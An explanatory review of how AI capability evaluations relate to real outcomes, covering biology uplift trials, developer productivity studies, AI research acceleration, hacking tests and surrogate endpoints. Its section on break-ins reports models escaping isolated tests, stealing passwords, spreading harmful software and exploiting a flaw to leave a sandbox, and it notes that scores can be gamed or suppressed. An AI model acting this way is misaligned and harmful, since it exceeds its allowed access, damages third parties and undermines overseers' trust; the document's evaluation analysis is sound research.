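Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked for evidence in partial progress. Once they had the results, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The model gave an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

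The same model estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, while the raw ratio was 0.79. The raw ratio counts only the nine people who finished, but the model also uses how far the other 144 got. The model gains precision by assuming that AI has similar effects on different tasks. If AI helped with cell culture but hindered DNA assembly, as the raw figures weakly suggest, the pooled estimate could be misleading. The team also chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

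The team then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last step of DNA assembly. Active Site's summary gives the result as 16 of 17 steps. In another statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

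A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead for several steps without further help from AI.

The steps also test a weaker hypothesis. About half the participants reached some of them, so a difference between the groups is easier to detect, but someone who stops one step short has not made a virus. Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress matters because people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible, but eight weeks was too short to show it.

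### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a large uplift when novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with no laboratory work. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests models, and SecureBio.

Two groups of people took part. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task each, either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

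With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about 3.5 times. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that novices with AI match an expert who has plenty of time.

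The study has other weaknesses. Ten people supplied the answers on most of the benchmarks. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. These problems cast more doubt on the exact size of the uplift than on its existence, because only a very large bias could turn 5% into 28%.

One task, a long virology design problem, showed no uplift. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. The researchers had given every participant the paper that described the key method, and they suspect this removed AI's main advantage, which was finding and explaining the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the explanation remains a guess.

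### Why both studies can be right

The two studies used many of the same models, so progress in AI explains little of the difference between their results. They tested different hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues asked whether AI improves novices' answers to biology problems, and the evidence strongly suggests that it does. Hong and colleagues asked whether AI helps more novices finish a sequence of physical tasks. AI could greatly improve novices' answers and still have little or no effect on how many finish the tasks.

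The two results conflict with the hypothesis that uplift on paper carries over fully to the laboratory. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.16, a 6.6% success rate would have become 23%, and about 17 people in the AI group would have finished instead of the 4 who did. Even with the baseline estimated from both groups, the laboratory result fits "no uplift" about 16 times as well as it fits this hypothesis. The laboratory result is still quite compatible with a 1.5-fold uplift.

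The benchmarks correctly showed that these models could answer hard virology questions and that novices could use them to do so. But an evaluator who estimated from the written results how much the models would help novices in the laboratory would have been wrong.

### Bad advice in the DNA task

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which examines in more detail how the AI group failed. They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on DNA assembly. This task starts with a puzzle that needs no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them.

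By the original count, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly. It looked as though people knew what to do but could not carry it out in the lab.

The original count of 56 people who could have succeeded at the bench was too high, because it included anyone whose request contained the right pieces, even if they had also asked for wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Since 12 of them did, the success rate for the manual part was 41% rather than 21%.

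Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% a possible maximum. People who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have done worse there even with the right pieces. On the generous assumption that all 60 had started correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Correct advice would then have turned a slight disadvantage into an uplift of about 1.75.

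The recount does not change the main result, since the team checked the finished DNA directly and four people still completed the sequence. But it affects the step-by-step comparison, because "requested the correct materials" was one of the 22 steps. If AI users tended to order more pieces at once, they could have led at that step without understanding the puzzle any better.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they handle badly written prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but we can't tell from it how many novices would succeed, because nobody has yet tried the better advice in the laboratory.

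### Tacit skill, model error or poor use

Before the reanalysis, one popular explanation for the result was tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill depends on muscle and sense memory, and that people learn it from a mentor at the bench, not by reading. The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) treats as open questions whether a lack of this knowledge is what limits would-be attackers and whether AI meaningfully lowers the barrier.

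The trial offers some support for this explanation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description.

The pattern across tasks fits this explanation less well. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would raise success by 27 percentage points at DNA assembly, 21 at virus production and only 5 at cell culture. The AI group actually did 14 points better at cell culture, which depends heavily on clean technique and a practised eye, and 3 points worse at DNA assembly, which begins with a problem on paper. If a lack of manual skill were the only cause, AI should have helped most with DNA assembly. The individual differences are uncertain, but they suggest that faulty advice was at least part of the cause.

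Participants may also have used the models badly. In the computer-based study, the models alone usually scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so people evidently failed to ask for good answers or rejected the ones they got. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

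In the laboratory trial, some participants barely used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to one. Heavier users didn't do detectably better at cell culture, but the estimate was imprecise. For each standard deviation of extra use, the interval ran from somewhat lower odds of success to nearly three times the odds. Over time, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

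Poor use of a model is hard to separate from the model's own errors. An experienced biologist might have noticed that a model had recommended the wrong pieces of DNA, or given it details that led it to the right ones, but a novice could do neither. If newer models need less context and make fewer mistakes, they reduce both problems.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the bottleneck is manual skill, better models will change little. If it is faulty advice, uplift should rise as models improve, and if it is poor use of the models, uplift should rise as people get more practice. A future trial could help distinguish these explanations by giving a third group a correct written plan for every task. If that group did no better than the internet group, better advice from AI probably wouldn't help much either.

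### Whether the trial understates uplift

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. Their participants had eight weeks, received four hours of training in using AI, and were not allowed to study outside the sessions. They used general-purpose models without specialised biology tools. A determined person with a year and a newer model might get much more help.

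In other respects the trial was easier than real life. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA task, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Most of these conditions helped both groups, so they probably inflated the success rates more than the ratio between them. Leaving out the purchase of materials could have lowered the measured uplift, because Anthropic's earlier trial of acquisition plans suggested that models may help with that step.

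The low success rates also caused a problem like the floor effect on a test that is too hard. When about 94% of people fail with or without AI, the main result doesn't capture nearly all the help that AI gives them. That help shows up only in partial successes, where it is harder to interpret.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

The participants were beginners at laboratory work, but they were not representative of the public. About 81% were undergraduates. Half studied biological sciences, and another third studied other sciences or engineering. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the norm of 100. Their results may therefore overstate how often an ordinary person would succeed.

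The trial's results may also understate how much AI helps people with more training. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and apply good advice to work they already understand. The trial found no sign that AI gave more help to participants with more biology experience, but all of them had little, so the finding can't be extended to graduate students. Active Site has suggested extending the method to people with PhD-level training. An attack would probably involve whoever has the best chance of success, so the average novice may matter less than a small number of capable people, and a trial that only nine participants finished provides little evidence about them.

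Even so, nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI, so some beginners can do this work.

### What a repeat could show

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the 2025 results and asked them to predict how an AI group would do in later trials. The median forecast was that 7% of the group would finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure began with bad advice.

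The 2025 results changed the forecasters' view of the danger only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. They said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found a much stronger result, in which 25% of the AI group finished and only 5% of the internet group did.

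A repeat trial of the same size would almost certainly detect that fivefold uplift, but it could not distinguish a 7% success rate from the 2025 rate of 5.2%, because in a group of 77 the difference is one or two people.

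## Software and hacking tests compared with what happened in use

Evaluators can check programming and hacking tests against real outcomes more directly than they can biology tests. Programmers publish much of their work, so outsiders can count what they finish. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

### Experienced programmers on their own projects

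By early 2025, AI models were doing well on programming benchmarks, and most studies had found that AI tools made programmers more productive. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) doubted that those studies measured productivity on real work. One study had asked people to build a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the models' training data. Others counted lines of code or commits (saved batches of changes), which AI can increase without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing.

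Researchers at METR ran a randomised trial on real work. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

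The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers calculated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without it) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Developers had forecast −24%, machine-learning experts −38% and economists −39%. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

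The interval excludes all three forecasts by a wide margin but almost reaches zero, so the trial is much stronger evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown. It tested old tools, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, with people who knew their projects so well that AI could add little to what they knew. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap of 39 percentage points between what developers believed and what happened still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

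### A trial that lost its comparison group

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut working time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Taken at face value, the newcomers' result rules out the 24% reduction that developers had forecast a year earlier.

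METR thinks the real saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and other people refused to join the trial. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

The size of this error depends on which hypothesis is true. The more time AI saves, the more reason developers have to withhold the tasks it helps with most. Those tasks are then missing from the data, which biases the measured effect towards zero when the true effect is large. METR calls its figures a likely lower bound and the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

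The refusals themselves don't prove that the saving was large. Developers in the first trial had expected a saving too, and they were wrong.

In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. If respondents exaggerated by the same factor for both dates, the ratio between the two estimates would not change, so the rise is easier to believe than either figure, unless enthusiasm for AI had also grown.

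### More code than finished software

Records of what programmers publish avoid the problem of self-reporting. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, because many who appear not to use AI today may use it privately.

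The tools belonged to three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level expected without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
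| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An evaluator could report that AI raised output by 180% or by 30%, depending on whether she counted commits or releases. She couldn't use a fixed correction to convert one measure into another. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents working alongside the developer raised lines by 741% and releases by 20%. Lines of code therefore overstate the rise in releases by a factor of 23 for autocomplete and 37 for agents, but they correctly rank agents above autocomplete.

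The gains probably shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other. If the two start with equal weight in the standard formula and human effort stays fixed, doubling the amount of code raises finished output by 21%, and multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%. Even unlimited code would not raise it noticeably more.

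The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined and hardly changed in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and keen adopters may differ from other developers in ways that matching can't correct for.

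### What a coding benchmark can show about research speed

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research caused by AI itself. Coding benchmarks seem relevant, since much of that research consists of writing and running code. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows what they leave out. If AI speeds up a share p of the working time by a factor s, and the rest goes at its old pace, then

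overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That work goes 2 times as fast | 8 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

A coding benchmark gives some information about s and none about p. A very low score would be good evidence against a large speed-up, because a model that can't write working code won't save engineers much time. A high score is compatible with any figure in the table, and even with a slowdown like the one in METR's first trial. METR's time horizons have the same limitation, as well as the separate problem of how to score cheating.

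Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and gives internal figures instead. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and mentioned METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains.

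Yet in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. The three figures can all be roughly right, because they describe the amount of code, each person's output and the pace of the whole company. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

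Some of Anthropic's internal tests separate models very well without measuring research speed. In one, a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures are not real-world training speed-ups. In another test, a model proposes the next step in a real research session. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time at moments Anthropic had chosen because the researcher went astray. When the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

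Anthropic has since tried to measure something closer to p. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that rates the company's research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That share does not show how much time Claude saved. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

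In November, METR published a review for which Anthropic gave it confidential data and interviews with staff. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main conclusion was that model capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

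This doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's August judgement. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for slightly more than half of the increase, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.5 times. According to Zvi, that is also the minimum Anthropic gave in September. METR's interval extends well above and below a doubling, so it doesn't settle the matter. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much". He also accepts that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to check.

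Benchmarks contributed to METR's estimate through the rate at which scores rose from one model to the next, which measures what the research has produced. A single model's coding score is a poor guide to how much that model speeds up research. Measuring the rate still depended on inside access, because the acceleration was much harder to see in public models alone.

### The simulated network attack

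In hacking, a model can do the whole job itself, so fewer human steps separate the test from the outcome. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) April 2026 test of the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

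Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, so much of the model's lead came from the three it finished.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, a month later, a newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts. This was twice the earlier rate, though two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely.

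Raising the token limit helped strong models more than weak ones. The Decoder observes that older models such as GPT-4o soon stopped improving on The Last Ones, while the newest kept improving steeply beyond a million tokens. A low limit would therefore have hidden much of the difference between them. AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

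AISI also says its test networks are easier to attack than real ones because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. A model that would set off every alarm can therefore score as well as a stealthy one, even though a real security team might stop only the first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it expected undefended networks to soon be too easy to separate the best models.

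### What defenders found

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared about fifteen hacking benchmarks with evidence from outside the tests. The combined benchmarks put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they compared the two on tests where both scored near the maximum.

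Most of these benchmarks measure skill at exploiting known flaws, but the outside evidence mainly concerned a different skill, finding new ones. At 21 organisations, including companies that used the model to check their software, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so much of the rise may have come from searching harder. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that there was a clear advance in exploiting flaws but no clear advance in finding them on a fixed budget.

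### Break-ins at real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and gained access to systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then examined 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest from April, its models broke into three real organisations.

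Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application. The models used basic techniques on weakly protected systems, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

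These break-ins support AISI's conclusion about weakly defended systems. They would be unsurprising if recent models could attack such systems by themselves, and very surprising if the models could succeed only in simulations. AISI's test had no defenders, which turned out to be fairly realistic for these victims. The real attackers also had to get into the network, a stage the test skipped by placing the model inside at the start.

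The comparison is looser as a check on a prediction. AISI had tested Mythos Preview, which was not one of the three models involved. Some of the break-ins may also have happened before AISI published its results, though nobody knew of them then.

AISI's success rates, in contrast, can't be used to estimate how often an attack on a real organisation would work. The unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. A model that could break into only one in 10,000 randomly chosen systems would still have about a 59% chance of breaking into at least one of 9,000. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can look for the weakest, so even a very low success rate per target may be dangerous. A test on a single network can't measure the chance of finding a weak target among thousands.

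Six runs out of 141,006 is no better as an estimate of skill. Most of the models had no reason to leave the simulation, and Anthropic looked for runs that had reached real systems, not for a representative sample of attacks. The company says that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Nobody gave an older model, or a person with ordinary hacking tools, the same opportunity. The incidents therefore show that these models can break into some real systems, but not how much more they can do than earlier models or how much they would help a human attacker.

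These cases are also weak evidence about well-defended targets. Anthropic's three cases would be about equally likely whether its models could defeat strong defences or only weak ones, because the models never needed to do anything difficult. The OpenAI case suggests greater skill, since its models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape. According to Anthropic, this happened during testing on CyberGym, a benchmark that Epoch AI considers essentially saturated, so CyberGym scores could not have revealed the extra skill.

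### Why resemblance to the real task helps

AISI's network test predicts what happens in use more directly than a coding benchmark does, because fewer steps remain after the model succeeds. When an AI tool writes working code, people still have to review it, release it and find users for it, and the novices in the biology trial had to carry out the models' advice by hand. A hacking model attacks the same kinds of machines in the test as in real use, and a successful break-in is itself the harm.

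The test network has to resemble the particular target. An undefended network is a reasonable stand-in for a neglected company server but a poor one for a bank with a security team watching for alarms. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its networks. If a model's success rate falls sharply when evaluators add these defences, its earlier score was a poor guide to attacks on well-defended systems, but if the rate hardly changes, the score was a better guide than its critics assumed.

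Realism also makes testing more dangerous. Anthropic points out that hacking tests often include realistic details, so its models could not have known from a convincing target alone that they had left the simulation. The company now wants evaluators to protect test environments as carefully as any other system its models run in, and to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk of another break-in.

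## Tying test scores to real outcomes

Evaluators can make a hacking test more realistic by adding defenders to the network, but they can't make tests for the gravest biological harms realistic in the same way. A biology score may therefore reliably show that one model is more capable than another without showing how much either would help a novice. To learn how much help a score represents, someone has to measure the outcome itself for a few models and compare the results with their scores. Medical researchers have been doing something similar for decades, with mixed success.

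### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. A trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

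This has two main conditions. The surrogate must help us predict the outcome, and once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, also knowing which treatment they received must not improve that prediction. The surrogate therefore has to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. A definition that meets one requirement may easily fail the other.

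Prentice required a valid surrogate only to discriminate between a treatment that has an effect and one that has none. He did not require it to show how large the effect is, because he thought that requirement would be much harder to apply.

A measurement can track an outcome closely and still fail this test. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes three new drugs that suppressed a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. People with this condition had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. American regulators approved the drugs for severe cases, and more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them, although no trial had checked whether they prevented deaths.

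A trial then enrolled heart attack survivors whose irregular beats had responded to one of the drugs, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking either of two of these drugs died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, so the drugs had made death about 2.5 times as likely.

The irregular beats showed which patients were at high risk, but not whether a drug would help or harm them. Fleming and DeMets warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." They suspect that the drugs also affected survival in some way that didn't involve the irregular beats.

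The same could happen with AI models. Models with higher benchmark scores may generally give more uplift, but raising a model's score won't necessarily raise its uplift. A developer could raise the score by training the model on thousands of similar questions without making it any better at guiding a beginner. Prentice's second condition requires two models with the same score to give the same uplift, and it would fail if one explained things more clearly.

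A single trial usually has too little power to check that condition, so researchers now combine many trials, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software. A 2024 reporting guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

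### SecureBio's hierarchy and correlates of uplift

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are theoretical arguments, tests of the model alone, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual attacks and near misses. SecureBio leaves out demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a model, because it regards them as a way of presenting evidence.

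SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have succeeded without AI, so even after an attack, investigators might struggle to show that AI made the difference. Laboratory studies can also be too small to provide strong evidence. The essay describes an experiment with ten friends and a rented lab as hardly better than anecdote, and the Active Site trial as the only one large enough so far.

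Its main proposal is to connect the two middle tiers. Vaccine researchers use "correlates of protection", immune measurements that predict whether a vaccine will work. SecureBio wants to find similar "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict trial results. Researchers would start with records of how participants used the models. If one model led people to make a common laboratory mistake and another helped them avoid it, the two models should also score differently on a benchmark question about that method. They would also check whether the difference in uplift between two models matched the difference in their benchmark scores.

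This is more demanding than looking for a correlation, because it requires explaining why the score and the outcome should move together. Rodriguez and colleagues provided part of that explanation when they traced many failures in the DNA task to bad advice and found that newer models avoid several of the same mistakes. A question about choosing pieces of DNA is therefore a promising correlate, but a second trial would have to show that models with better answers help more novices complete the task.

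### Trials every six months

In his post for METR, Righetti suggests running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. A trial for each model would be impractical, since four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

Righetti argues that cost is a smaller obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench cost far more than SecureBio estimates for a typical benchmark. Evaluators can rerun benchmarks cheaply, but he points out that models now beat most of them within months, so a developer who wants a test that models still fail has to keep paying for new ones.

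He considers staff the scarcer resource. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including laboratory pilots, ethics approval and recruitment. He thinks an experienced team could go faster.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers run four trials, each with a different model but with the same tasks and similar participants. They also test all four models on the same biology benchmark. All the numbers in this example are invented.

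| Model | Benchmark score | Uplift measured in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1.1 |
| B | 40 | 1.5 |
| C | 50 | 1.4 |
| D | 60 | 2.0 |

The straight line that fits these results best is

predicted uplift = 0.33 + 0.026 × score.

The scores now have an absolute meaning, at least for the task in the trial. Each 10 points goes with an extra 0.26 of uplift, and a new model that scores 70 has a predicted uplift of 2.15. The correlation between score and uplift is about 0.9, which looks strong.

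The prediction is still very uncertain. The standard 95% prediction interval is

prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sₓₓ).

Here s is the typical distance of the trial results from the line (about 0.20), and n is the number of trials. x is the new model's score, x̄ is the average score in the trials (45), and Sₓₓ is the sum of the squared differences between the trial scores and that average (500). The multiplier t accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from only a few trials, and is 4.3 for four trials. The interval runs from 0.8 to 3.5, so the new model could give no uplift or more than triple the success rate.

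| Trials available | Predicted uplift at a score of 70 | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (models A to C) | 1.8 | −4.5 to 8.0 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| 20 | 2.15 | 1.7 to 2.6 |

The last two rows assume that more trials would leave the line, the scatter and the spread of scores unchanged. With three trials, the interval is useless and includes negative uplift, which is impossible. Ten trials would give a useful prediction, but at two a year they would take five years.

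Testing several models in each trial would be quicker. Each model would need its own group of participants, but all of them could share one comparison group without AI. If that group happened to do unusually well, every model's measured uplift would fall by the same factor. The models would stay in the same order, but the absolute scale, which the trial was meant to establish, would be wrong.

The example's assumptions about the trials are also optimistic. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, measuring an uplift of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.2 requires about 1,300 people per group. Researchers could get comparable precision from fewer than 80 per group by using a task that about half the participants complete, such as cell culture. Active Site acknowledges that such tasks are less direct proxies for completing the whole sequence, so researchers would be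 calibrating one proxy against another.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar formula that predicts uplift from several benchmarks at once, with separate formulas for biology and hacking. Using more benchmarks requires more trials, because a formula with a constant and three benchmarks would generally fit the results of four trials perfectly even if the scores were random numbers.

They would save new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 3, the example's predicted uplift of 2.15 would not trigger a trial, even though 3 is well within the interval. A cautious developer should instead compare the threshold with the top of the interval.

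The paper's suggested standards for substitute tasks are fairly weak. One example requires a substitute to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, which would narrow the range of likely results by only about 13%. The appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the substitute and uplift on the real task, which would explain about 6% of the variation and narrow the range by about 3%.

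### Why the relation can break

Prentice warned that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate in trials of drugs that lower it, but probably not in trials of drugs that lower cholesterol. Each new AI model is in effect a new treatment, and the formula linking test scores to real outcomes comes from older models.

Leaked answers or training aimed at the benchmark, for example, would raise the score without raising uplift. A model that watched a novice through a camera and corrected their technique might provide far more uplift in a laboratory without doing any better on written questions. SecureBio adds that a company could suppress a model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying capability kept growing.

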